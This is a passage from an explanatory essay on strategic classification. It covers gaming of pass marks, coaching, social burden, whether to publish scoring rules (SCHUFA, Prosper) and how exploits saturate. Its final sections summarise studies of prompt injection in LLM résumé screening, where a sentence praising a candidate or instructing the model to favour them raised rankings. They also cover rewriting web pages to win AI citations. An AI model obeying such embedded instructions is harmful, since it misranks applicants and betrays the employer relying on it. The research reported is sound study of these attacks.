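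*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) similarly criticises the standard model for assuming that everyone responds perfectly, which leads to overly strict pass marks. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the mark gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An evaluator that raised its mark fully on the first day would penalise people who had not yet heard such advice.

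Coaching increases this burden even though it makes faking easier. If everyone is coached, each point takes half as much to fake, so the evaluator needs a mark of 90 to keep out everyone below 70. The 200 qualified people between 70 and 90 then have to fake, twice as many as before, and they spend 0.50 each on average. The social burden doubles to 0.33.

### When only some people are coached

If half the applicants at every level of ability are coached, no single mark gives the right result for everyone. Coached people can add 20 points and uncoached people only ten:

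| Pass mark | Coached people pass from | Uncoached people pass from | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail | Social burden, coached | Social burden, uncoached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 85 | 65 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 90 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Hu and colleagues prove this for any two groups when one can manipulate its results more easily than the other. A pass mark below 80 or above 90 only adds errors, so a sensible evaluator stays within that range. Everyone who passes by mistake then belongs to the group that can fake more easily, and everyone who fails by mistake belongs to the other group. The evaluator could avoid both errors by setting a mark of 90 for coached people and 80 for the rest, but it can't tell who was coached. Where ease of faking follows race or income, Hu and colleagues point out that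 evaluators can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially legally protected ones.

All three marks in the table produce 50 errors. This is a special case that Hu and colleagues identify, in which the groups are the same size, abilities are evenly spread, each extra point costs the same and both kinds of error matter equally. The highest mark in the range is best for the evaluator if each extra point costs more than the one before, and the lowest is best if each costs less. The best mark also depends on how ability is distributed. Often fewer people have higher abilities, with more in the 60s than in the 70s, for example. The evaluator then makes the fewest errors with a mark of 90, and all of them fall on qualified people who had no coach.

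When the number of errors gives no reason to prefer one mark over the other, an operator can compare their social burden. Averaged over the two groups, it is about 0.13 at a mark of 80 and 0.50 at 90, so an operator who cares at all about qualified applicants would choose 80.

Even a mark of 80 creates an inequality that a routine fairness check would miss. All the qualified people in both groups pass, but the uncoached bear twice the burden. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that groups can have equal pass rates among their qualified members and still bear very different burdens. Milli and colleagues call the difference in burden the social gap and prove that it never shrinks as the mark rises. In the example, it grows from 0.08 at a mark of 80 to 0.33 at 90. These figures include the effort uncoached people would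 need to reach the mark, even if they would give up instead.

Unequal burdens can also arise when faking is equally hard for everyone, if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that counts grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who isn't a native speaker may also make such errors, and then has to raise their score more to pass. They found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raises its cutoff to protect itself against gaming therefore puts a greater burden on creditworthy black borrowers. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed how hard it is to raise one, so their calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

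Hu and colleagues show that giving everyone free coaching can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the evaluator has set the mark at 80 and now pays to coach the uncoached half. Everyone can then add up to 20 points, so the evaluator raises the mark to 90 and makes no errors, but no applicant gains. A qualified person at 75 who had no coach used to spend 0.50 to pass and now spends 0.75. One at 85 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.25. People who were already coached also spend more, and those of them between 60 and 70 no longer pass.

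In Hu and colleagues' example, the evaluator pays about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs. It then raises the mark from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and again no candidate benefits. The harm comes from the higher mark, so they advise an evaluator that offers help to keep classifying people as before. In the earlier example, free coaching with the mark held at 80 would benefit the people who had no coach, but the evaluator would pass 100 unqualified people instead of 50. If the mark had been 90 from the start, free coaching would have let the qualified uncoached people between 70 and 80 pass and removed the remaining errors without a change to the mark.

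### When the same effort improves the person

So far, effort has raised the score without changing ability. If studying took the same effort, 0.10 a point, the 100 people between 60 and 70 would really be qualified by the time they reached a mark of 70, and the evaluator would make no errors. Raising the mark to 80 would then be a mistake, because reaching it would take those people more effort than passing is worth to them, so they would have no reason to study.

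If people can either study or fake, they choose whichever takes less effort. Suppose studying takes 0.08 units of effort per point and faking takes 0.10, with the pass mark at 70. Everyone who needs points studies, and 125 unqualified people become qualified. Then a coach reduces the effort of faking to 0.05 per point. Everyone who needs points now fakes, and the evaluator wrongly passes 200 unqualified people. The coaching has also removed the reason 125 people had to learn.

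*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice for lenders and schools. A loan applicant can take a course in managing money, which makes them a better borrower, or rearrange their spending across credit cards, which doesn't. The lender can often classify everyone correctly by raising its cutoff, but it then misses the chance to turn some applicants into better borrowers. Schools face a similar problem when they offer several routes to a diploma. Each student takes the easiest route, so a route that leads some students to learn may give others an easy way to fake being qualified. The paper gives an efficient method for choosing, from a given list of routes, the set that produces the most qualified graduates without passing anyone unqualified. If the school tolerates a few unqualified graduates, finding the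 best set becomes computationally hard.

A grading rule can also make studying the better choice even when faking raises any single mark faster. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, explain this with a teacher who grades a test and homework, and a student who has a fixed amount of time. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds three to the homework alone.

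If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds three points to the final grade, while an hour of studying adds two. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5 points, while an hour of studying still adds two because it raises both marks. In this simple version, studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

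No choice of weights works if the shortcuts are too good. If an hour of studying added only one point to each mark, a student could get the same result from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if shortcuts can match an hour of studying in less than an hour, no rule that rewards higher marks can make studying the best choice. They also prove that if shortcuts can't, some weighted sum of the marks will make studying the best choice, so a more complicated formula isn't needed.

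Coaching can turn a solvable case into an unsolvable one. In the original classroom, a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying to match an hour of study. If a coach makes both shortcuts twice as productive, the student needs only 20 minutes of each. The shortcuts then take less time than studying, and the teacher can't fix this by changing the weights. The teacher needs another measurement that studying improves and the shortcuts don't.

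The result about weighted sums applies to a single student, or to students for whom effort pays off in the same way. Ahmadi and colleagues cite later work by Alon and others in which more complicated rules can do better when students differ. Pass marks also complicate the analysis, because people stop making an effort once they expect to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to such cases, and to people who don't fully know the rule or what their effort will change.

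Kleinberg and Raghavan leave it to the evaluator to decide which effort is worth encouraging. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* reviews work suggesting that an evaluator that isn't sure can learn from how people respond. If many people raise a feature and their later performance doesn't improve, the feature was probably only a sign of quality, not a cause of it.

### How well the assumptions hold

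Many people can't work out the best response to a rule even when they are shown it, although the basic model assumes that they know the rule and can do this. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on preparing a college application. Participants saw a chart with the exact weight that an AI system gave to each part of the application, and divided ten hours among the parts. Each extra hour on the same part brought a smaller gain.

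| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| 4 | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| 2 | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| 4 | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, about two hours too little with two parts and four hours too little with four. In the version with four unequal parts, 18 of the 24 people spent time on the least important one, where any time was wasted. The survey took about five and a half minutes, and people might think harder about their own applications. But real rules are more complicated than a bar chart with four bars, and people often have to guess them.

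Ebrahimi and colleagues show that clumsy gaming can harm the evaluator. If the pass mark is 80, a qualified person who starts at 72 and misjudges what the rule rewards may reach only 79 and fail. When enough qualified people fail this way, the evaluator would be better off if everyone gamed the rule competently.

A coach who knows the weights can do the calculation once and tell people how to spend their ten hours. The assumption that people respond perfectly may therefore fit a well-coached group better than a person working alone, at least when the advice is right. There is little direct evidence on this. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) still lists as future work capturing how people really respond and evaluating methods on real people.

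The evaluator also has to estimate how much a person loses by faking. Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in this estimate matter, using 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of local places. They guessed roughly how much changing each of 15 features would hurt a spammer. Removing a link, for example, may defeat the purpose of the message, whereas adding words does almost no harm. They then calculated how spammers would respond if these guesses were wrong. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even with a small amount of gaming. This suggests that a rough estimate of the losses is better than ignoring them, but the responses came from a formula and not from spammers, and estimating the losses for real applicants is a separate problem.

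The rule itself can also change the cost of gaming it. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point to American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In simulations based partly on admissions data, a rule designed to account for such changes made more errors at first but fewer overall, partly because it shifted costs in ways that made later gaming harder. If an evaluator sets its mark at 80 because faking costs 0.10 a point, the mark may attract coaches who reduce that cost to 0.05.

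Finally, the model treats each person's choice as independent of everyone else's. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) drops this assumption. It treats the cost of changing a feature as a price that sellers set according to demand, so one applicant's decision affects what others pay. The value of passing can also depend on other people. It stays at 1 if everyone who reaches the mark gets a certificate, but if an employer interviews only the top 50 applicants, each additional person who fakes makes it harder for the others to get an interview.

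## How much of the scoring rule to reveal

The calculations so far assume that people know the pass mark, but an operator can keep the scoring rule secret, publish all of it, or publish part of it. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it also makes it harder for qualified people to find out what earns a high score. Whether secrecy makes the scores more accurate depends on which effect is larger.

### Why secrecy leaks

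An evaluator that hides its rule still has to announce its decisions. Each applicant knows roughly what they submitted and whether it passed, so friends can compare several results and guess the rule. Hardt and colleagues argued against relying on secrecy for this reason, and because somebody might leak the rule.

In early 2018, when the German credit agency SCHUFA's scoring formula was still secret, two non-profits started OpenSCHUFA, a project to reconstruct it from records that people requested from the agency and then donated. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Opening a bank account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check.

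Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018), one of the two, reports that people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests in ten months and donated about 3,000 records, which journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed. Age, sex and the number of times a person had moved house all seemed to affect the score, and young men often got worse scores. Columbia Journalism Review, which interviewed one of the journalists, describes the same pattern. But the project could not tell how much each factor counted, or whether SCHUFA used it directly. The project had planned to appeal to groups missing from the donations, but from May 2018 SCHUFA gave people much less data about themselves, and new donations were no longer usable.

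Secrecy protected the formula but not the general direction in which several factors affected the score. Much coaching passes on this kind of partial knowledge. A small mistake in it can misdirect many people, though an evaluator may see no harm in their having a nearly correct idea of the rule.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure what secrecy does to accuracy. They write f for the rule that the evaluator uses and f̂ ("f-hat") for people's guess at it. The error err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom the evaluator misjudges when it applies f and they respond to f̂. If they know the rule, the share is err(f, f). The price of opacity is the difference:

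price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

A positive price means that the evaluator would make fewer errors if it published the rule.

In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants have evenly spread abilities, and those at 70 or above are qualified. Applicants can fake up to ten points, so a published pass mark of 80 makes no errors. Now suppose the evaluator hides the mark and people conclude from their friends' results that it is 79. Their version of the rule is 99% accurate, since it misclassifies only the ten people whose honest scores lie between 79 and 80. But the qualified people between 70 and 79 raise their scores only to 79, and those between 79 and 80 don't raise theirs because they think they have already passed. All 100 of them fail, so the price of opacity is ten percentage points.

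A guess of 81 does much less damage. Everyone from 71 up can reach 81 and passes, and only the ten people between 70 and 71 wrongly give up. A guess that is slightly too low does more damage because people who fake do no more than they think necessary, so they all score exactly the mark they guessed and fail.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes the "enlargement set". They prove that everyone in it would have passed if the evaluator had published the rule, and fails because it did not. As long as the rule itself stays the same, secrecy therefore never helps anyone pass. It improves accuracy if most of the people it stops are unqualified and reduces accuracy if most are qualified. In the example, this depends on the mark:

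| Pass mark | Errors if published | Errors if secret and people guess one point too low | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 unqualified people pass | None | −10 points |
| 75 | 50 unqualified people pass | 50 qualified people fail | 0 |
| 80 | None | 100 qualified people fail | +10 points |

The table shows that a higher mark only works if qualified people know how high it is. An operator who raises the mark because of worries about gaming would therefore be making a mistake by also hiding it.

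Secrecy helps when the evaluator has made no allowance for faking, as with the mark of 70. Even then, the benefit depends on what people believe the mark is. If they guess 71 instead of 69, 90 of the 100 unqualified people still pass. Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy reduced the evaluator's error in a simulation with two overlapping groups of people, however many examples people saw.

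They show that secrecy must increase errors if it changes the result for more than twice the share of people whom the published rule would misjudge. Suppose the published rule misjudges 3% of people, so at most 3% are unqualified and pass. If secrecy then fails 7% of people who would have passed under the published rule, at least 4% of people are qualified but now fail, so secrecy creates more errors than it removes.

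### The loan experiment

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on data from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They used six features that a borrower could change, such as available credit and the number of credit enquiries, to predict whether Prosper had graded each of 20,222 loan requests B or better. A standard classifier was right 84% of the time on the original data.

They then used the method of Hardt and colleagues, which accounts for gaming, and calculated how each borrower would respond. When borrowers knew the rule, its accuracy was close to that of the standard classifier on unaltered data. When they had to infer the rule from a few examples, accuracy was about nine percentage points lower. With 4,096 examples each, far more than anyone could collect from friends, it was still about four points lower. Even with 1,024 examples, many borrowers changed their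 features in the right direction but not far enough to qualify, like the applicants who guessed 79.

Creditworthy borrowers with few examples did worst. Of those whom the published rule would have approved, the secret one turned down roughly half.

Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also examine what particular borrowers would have learned from their friends and friends of friends. One borrower knew both people who had passed and people who had failed, correctly inferred that she would pass, and changed nothing. Another would also have passed, but most of the people she knew had failed, so she made changes she didn't need. A third would have passed too, but nearly everyone she knew had failed, and she lost the loan because of the changes she made in response. A fourth could have passed by making changes that were worth the effort, but wrongly concluded that the threshold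 was too far away and didn't try.

These responses came from a formula, and "creditworthy" here means that Prosper gave the request a good grade, not that the borrower repaid. The experiment may also overstate the benefit of publication because it assumes that people who know the rule respond perfectly. Most participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' college-application experiment did not respond perfectly, even though they could see the exact weights.

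A defender of secrecy could also object that the evaluator in the experiment used a rule designed for people who know it. An evaluator that knew what people believed could design a secret rule around those beliefs, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that it could learn a good one from data. They consider assuming such knowledge unrealistic, because an evaluator that hides its rule does not know how people will respond. An operator who surveys people about the advice they followed will know somewhat more, but those beliefs can change when a new video becomes popular.

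### What different groups can learn

Comparing friends' scores reveals only the effects of things that differ among the friends. If everyone a person knows went to the same kind of school, the comparison can't show whether the evaluator counts schools. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) studies a score that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. People infer the weights from earlier scores in their own group. They make no effort to change a feature if those scores give no information about its weight, because the effort could be useless or even lower their score.

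Suppose there are two features with weights w = (0.6, 0.8), and changing a feature by an amount a takes effort a²/2 for both groups. Each group then does best by raising each feature it can see by that feature's weight. A group that sees only the first feature raises it by 0.6 and gains 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in score. A group that sees both also raises the second by 0.8, which adds 0.64, for a total gain of 1.0. After subtracting the effort, the gains are 0.18 and 0.50. The people in the two groups may be equally able, and the difference comes entirely from whom they know.

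If the weights also describe true quality, the better-informed group really improves almost three times as much. Bechavod and colleagues show that the less informed group can get worse even when the evaluator chooses the rule that produces the most improvement overall.

The paper's example is easier to follow as an invented classroom where only command of English matters, but the scorer can also see how many practice tests each pupil takes. In the first group, practice tests replace real study, while in the second they encourage it. The scorer rewards English and deducts points for practice tests, because this gets the first group to study. Pupils in the second group can see from their friends' scores only that practice tests lose points, so they take fewer tests and study less, and their English gets worse. With the numbers in the paper's example, the second group would have improved if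 it had known the whole rule.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that unequal information can't make any group get worse if the groups face the same costs, or if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. The groups can still improve by very different amounts. In a test on Taiwanese credit data with equal costs, the gap in improvement was 0.34 between people aged 25 or under and older people, but only 0.05 between people with more and less education. The researchers assumed that people learn from others in the same category, so these figures are hypothetical rather than observed outcomes in Taiwan.

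Publishing the rule removes this source of inequality. If everyone knows the rule and its weights match true quality, no group's quality falls, even if adapting to the rule is harder for some groups than for others.

### Publishing part of the rule

Between these extremes, an evaluator can reveal something true about its rule without revealing all of it. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give the examples of a technology firm that tells candidates its interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender that tells clients it ignores collateral. People start with beliefs about which rules are likely, discard those that conflict with the announcement, and decide whether a better chance of passing is worth the effort.

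A vague announcement can help qualified people more than unqualified ones because qualified people start closer to the mark. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example has to use a mark of 75, perhaps because a contract fixes it. Without an announcement, people think any mark from 70 to 90 is equally likely.

| Announcement | Who fakes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is 75 | People from 65 to 75 | 50 unqualified people pass |
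| None | Nobody | 50 qualified people fail |
| The mark is between 74 and 80 | People from 70 to 80 | None |

Without an announcement, faking each extra point takes effort equal to 0.10 but adds only 0.05 to the chance of passing, so nobody does it. Once people know that the passing mark is between 74 and 80, each point in that range adds about 0.17. Anyone who fakes therefore does best to go all the way to 80, and only people who start at 70 or above can do that without losing more than they gain.

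The evaluator could get the same result, with the same effort from qualified people, by publishing a pass mark of 80, so the vague range is useful only when the mark is fixed. The range also stops working if people compare results. Once they notice that 76 passes, they will aim lower, and unqualified people can pass again.

In another example from Cohen and colleagues, rescaled here to 100 points, the evaluator can't raise the pass mark because it is already at the top of the scale. People are qualified from 95 and will fake up to 50 points to be sure of passing. The best published mark is 100, but everyone from 50 up can reach it, so the evaluator misjudges 45% of people. Now suppose the mark is still 100, but people don't know this and think there is a 90% chance that it is 90 and a 10% chance that it is 100. If passing is worth 1, going from 90 to 100 takes effort worth 0.20 and adds only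 0.10 to the chance of passing, so unqualified people stop at 90. Someone who starts at 95 or above already expects a 90% chance of passing and can remove the remaining doubt with effort worth 0.10 or less. As a result, all the qualified people pass and nobody else does.

The evaluator announces nothing new here, so strictly speaking this is an argument for secrecy. It also depends on most people confidently believing something false, and one applicant who scored 92, failed and told the others would be enough to correct them.

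Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for a single score, when each extra point is equally hard to gain and the pass mark is at or above the level at which people are qualified. Complete secrecy never passes more unqualified people than full publication does, and full publication never fails more qualified people than any form of withholding. The choice therefore depends partly on which error is worse. An examiner who certifies electricians may care most about not passing unqualified people, while a charity that awards hardship grants may care most about not failing qualified ones.

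Even with a single score, finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, though there is an efficient method when people consider a limited list of marks equally likely. An operator is unlikely to know people's beliefs well enough to fine-tune a range. Revealing which features count, or which don't, is more realistic.

### When a secret rule changes

Operators often change their scoring rules, and people may keep responding to the old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator that judges people one after another and updates its rule as it learns. People can't see the current rule but know all the previous ones, much as university applicants may know the cut-offs from earlier years. They respond to a weighted average of the previous rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as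 the one that replaced it, with γ between 0 and 1.

In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the evaluator's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. An evaluator that corrects a mistake in its rule gets no immediate benefit, because qualified people keep aiming at the old target for a while.

Secrecy can also make it harder for the evaluator to learn. When people know the rule and can't meet it, they have no reason to change their features, so the evaluator sees the original ones. If they have to guess the rule, they may change their features and still fail, and the evaluator can't tell what the originals were. In the worst case, this multiplies the evaluator's mistakes by the number of original feature sets that could have led to the same submission.

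Both results are worst-case bounds for an evaluator that doesn't randomise, in a setting where some fixed rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it, so ordinary years will be less extreme. An operator who wants to keep a rule secret can still learn from one of the paper's methods, which changes the rule rarely. It keeps each version until that version has made a set number of mistakes (12 if γ is 0.9), so that people's beliefs have time to catch up. This conflicts with the common idea of changing a secret scorer often to keep coaches guessing, which also leaves honest applicants guessing.

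### The right to an explanation

People rejected by an evaluator have an interest in knowing why, whether or not telling them makes the evaluator more accurate. Without the reason, they can't correct a false record, challenge an unfair criterion or decide whether to try again.

People in the European Union have some legal right to know how they were scored. vzbv explains that since a ruling in December 2023, a credit score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether a person gets a contract. That person can then demand a human review and contest the result. In a later case from Austria, a mobile phone operator turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

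The ruling requires the evaluator to explain its procedure and principles but not to disclose its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An evaluator that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses the claim, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Germany has since added rules specifically for scoring, as part of a consumer credit law that iff (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, dates to 20 November 2026. Many evaluators in the EU therefore can't keep their scoring rules completely secret, and every explanation they give provides people with another, more informative example to share.

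The main argument against openness is that it can make a weak scorer worthless, as with the keyword grading that Edgenuity explained on its website. A company may also have spent a lot developing its scorer and not want competitors to copy it.

*Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that SCHUFA, which used to keep its scoring rule secret, introduced a score in March 2026 that people can calculate themselves. According to SCHUFA, the score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria, and consumers and companies now see the same number. The old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA acknowledges that it had to simplify the score to make it understandable. A simpler rule may be less accurate even before anyone games it, a drawback of publication that the models above leave out.

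Several of the criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their address, are hard to fake quickly. Reading a guide can't lengthen either one, so the scoring rule is safer to publish than a list of keywords.

Publication has created other problems. Between March and May 2026, people told consumer advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score when deciding whether to change providers. One person who regularly compared prices complained of losing points for switching. Staying with an expensive provider may protect a person's score without making them more likely to pay their bills, so it is gaming in the sense used here, and it costs them money. Others complained that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general explanations. vzbv selected these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common the problems are.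 But they suggest that a published formula is not always a sufficient explanation, and that before publishing a rule, an evaluator should check which everyday choices it will discourage.

At the same time, consumers could now object to particular criteria. One asked what their home had to do with their finances. In 2018, even finding out that moving house seemed to matter had taken thousands of donated records.

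### Conditions that favour each option

| Option | Conditions that favour it | Where to set the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Features are slow or expensive to fake, or the effort to change them improves the construct. Failing a qualified person is the worse error. Some groups have few contacts to learn from. The rule changes often. | High enough to allow for the faking that remains |
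| Partial publication | People have a right to reasons, but some features are easy to fake. The pass mark can't move. | At the fixed mark, or between the other two |
| Secrecy | Features are easy to fake and the effort improves nothing. Passing an unqualified person is the worse error. People rarely compare results. The rule is stable. | Close to the mark that would be right if nobody faked |

These conditions can conflict. An essay scorer may count features that are easy to fake, while many of its test takers don't know anyone who has passed. The operator could then publish the skill the test is meant to measure, the criteria that human graders use, marked examples and a list of things that don't count, but keep the software's exact features and weights secret. The graders' criteria can teach people what good work looks like, while the exact weights would mostly help them game the software.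 If the software rewards something very different from the published criteria, the operator should fix the scorer, because hiding the mismatch would mislead people who trust the criteria.

An operator can also estimate the price of opacity directly, using a few hundred volunteers and a reward for those who pass. Human judges first rate each volunteer's original submission for the construct. The operator then shows the full rule to a random half, lets everyone revise their work, and scores the results with the usual pass mark. The price of opacity for that scorer and pass mark is the error rate in the uninformed half minus the rate in the informed half. The volunteers should be free to ask friends and search for advice, as they would in real life, and the operator should compare the results of those who had someone to ask with those of volunteers who didn't.

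## How an exploit spreads and when it stops paying

An exploit can lose its value because too many people use it, but mostly when they are competing with each other, as when an employer interviews only the highest-ranked applicants. If everyone above a fixed mark passes, an exploit is worth the same to each person however many others use it. Edgenuity's keyword strings were like this, since one pupil's full marks didn't lower anyone else's.

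When people are scored against a fixed mark, an exploit normally keeps working until the evaluator changes the mark or the rule. In a ranking, the exploit's value can fall even if the operator does nothing, which is known as saturation.

Some evaluators fall between a fixed standard and a ranking. An exam board that adjusts its pass mark every year to keep the pass rate steady is in effect ranking candidates, although they see a fixed mark. A fixed mark can also feed into a ranking later, as when a university requires a certain English score but prefers applicants with higher ones. To forecast how an exploit will spread, an operator needs to know whether one person's success makes another's less likely.

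### Ten résumés in one ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured saturation. They gave a language model an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés, and asked it to rank all ten without ties. Some résumés contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications but either praised the candidate or instructed the model to favour the candidate over everyone else. The researchers shuffled the résumés in each round and compared each one's rank with its rank when no résumé contained the sentence.

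Candidates differed at most in years of experience. In the equal pool, all ten had five years, the minimum for the job. In the mixed pool, five had ten years and the other five had five years. The table shows the results over 100 rounds when a single résumé contained the sentence. "Success" is the share of rounds in which that résumé rose by at least one place.

| Model | Candidate with the sentence | Praise: places gained | Praise: success | Instruction: places gained | Instruction: success |
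|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal pool | 4.16 | 86.2% | 4.09 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Equal pool | 0.64 | 7.4% | 2.36 | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mixed pool, stronger | 1.46 | 59.2% | 1.96 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mixed pool, weaker | 3.04 | 41.0% | 6.50 | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mixed pool, stronger | 0.11 | 13.6% | 1.03 | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mixed pool, weaker | −0.04 | 6.8% | 2.64 | 45.6% |

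In the equal pool, either sentence moved a résumé up almost as far as possible on DeepSeek. The average starting place among ten is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. On GPT-4o-mini, praise had little effect, but the instruction worked in about 60% of rounds.

Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtook stronger ones, but they don't give a count. With the instruction on DeepSeek, overtaking must have been the usual result. At worst, the five weaker candidates start in places six to ten, which average eight. A gain of 6.5 places puts a weaker candidate at 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. Stronger candidates gained less largely because they started near the top.

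The researchers then added the sentence to more résumés, testing every possible combination of users over 30 rounds. In the equal pool on DeepSeek, the gain and the success rate fell steadily and were close to zero once about 80% of résumés contained the sentence. The instruction followed the same pattern on GPT-4o-mini, while praise had little effect no matter how many résumés used it. Another equal pool, in which everyone had ten years of experience, gave similar results. In the mixed pool, where only the stronger or only the weaker group used the sentence, its value also fell as more of that group adopted it.

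Some of this fall is arithmetic. If eight of ten equal candidates use a sentence that always puts them ahead of the other two, they fill the first eight places. Their average place is 4.5, only one better than the 5.5 they would average without it. If all ten use it, the average gain is zero.

The experiment used one job, small pools and nearly identical invented résumés, which probably made it easier for a single sentence to decide the order. Both models are old by late 2026, so the size of the gains may be out of date. Real hiring also seems far from the 80% level, at least for hidden text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés.

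### Newer results

Newer models can still be sensitive to presentation. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote résumés without changing the evidence of a candidate's competence and tested them on six open-model setups. Screeners that could identify stronger candidates could still change their decisions when only the presentation changed. But Chen and Xiao changed one résumé at a time, so their results don't show what happens when many applicants make the same changes.

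The best recent evidence on saturation comes from web pages, which site owners now rewrite so that AI search engines will cite them more. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Vacuum*, using 1,000 questions with five pages each. They had a language model rewrite zero to four of a page's rivals, then measured how prominently an AI-written answer cited the page. With five similar pages, each scores about 20.

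Adding statistics to a page raised its score from 20.03 to 23.08 on the model gpt-oss-120b when no rival had changed anything. As more rivals rewrote their pages, the scores from all the older methods fell. Once all four rivals had done so, pages that used a single technique scored below where everyone had started.

The researchers also trained a small model to read the rival pages and choose a combination of 15 techniques. Its score fell by only 11.4% as the number of rewritten rivals rose from zero to four. A trick may therefore stop working when many people use it, while those who can see what their rivals are doing may switch to another. The trained model's pages were also rated the least faithful to the original, at 4.90 compared with 8.29 for unaltered pages, though this measure doesn't distinguish invented claims from true additions.

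Some tricks may disappoint because they never worked well, rather than because too many people use them. In an older experiment, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), the gain from rewriting product listings shrank towards zero as up to ten sellers adopted the same method, but most methods had barely worked even for one seller. Of 54 cases on GPT-4o-mini, only three showed a statistically significant improvement, and none did on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method raised a retail listing by 0.36 places on average, while putting it first in the list that the model read raised it by 2.77.

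### Where adoption settles

Suppose an exploit is worth B to a person when nobody else uses it, and its value falls in a straight line to zero when everyone does. If a share p of people use it, the gain is B(1 − p). If using it costs k, people take it up while the gain is above k and drop it when the gain is below k. Adoption settles where the two are equal:

B(1 − p) = k, so p = 1 − k/B

With B = 1 and a cost of 0.3, adoption settles at 70%. At 60%, the gain would be 0.4, so more people would join, while at 80% it would be 0.2, so some would stop. With a cost of 0.6, adoption settles at 40%. Nobody uses the exploit if the cost is above B, and everyone does if the cost is zero.

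Raising the cost of gaming reduces how many people do it but may not reduce the total resources wasted on it. If the cost rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the number of people gaming falls from 70 to 40 out of 100, total spending increases from 21 to 24. The total rises until the cost reaches half of B, then falls.

The straight line is a simplification. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for one interview, and an exploit puts its users ahead of everyone else. The first user's chance rises from one in ten to certainty. With two users, each has a one in two chance, and with five, each has one in five. If the drawbacks of using the exploit equal 0.3 of the interview's value, three people will use it, because a fourth would bring each user's chance down to 0.25.

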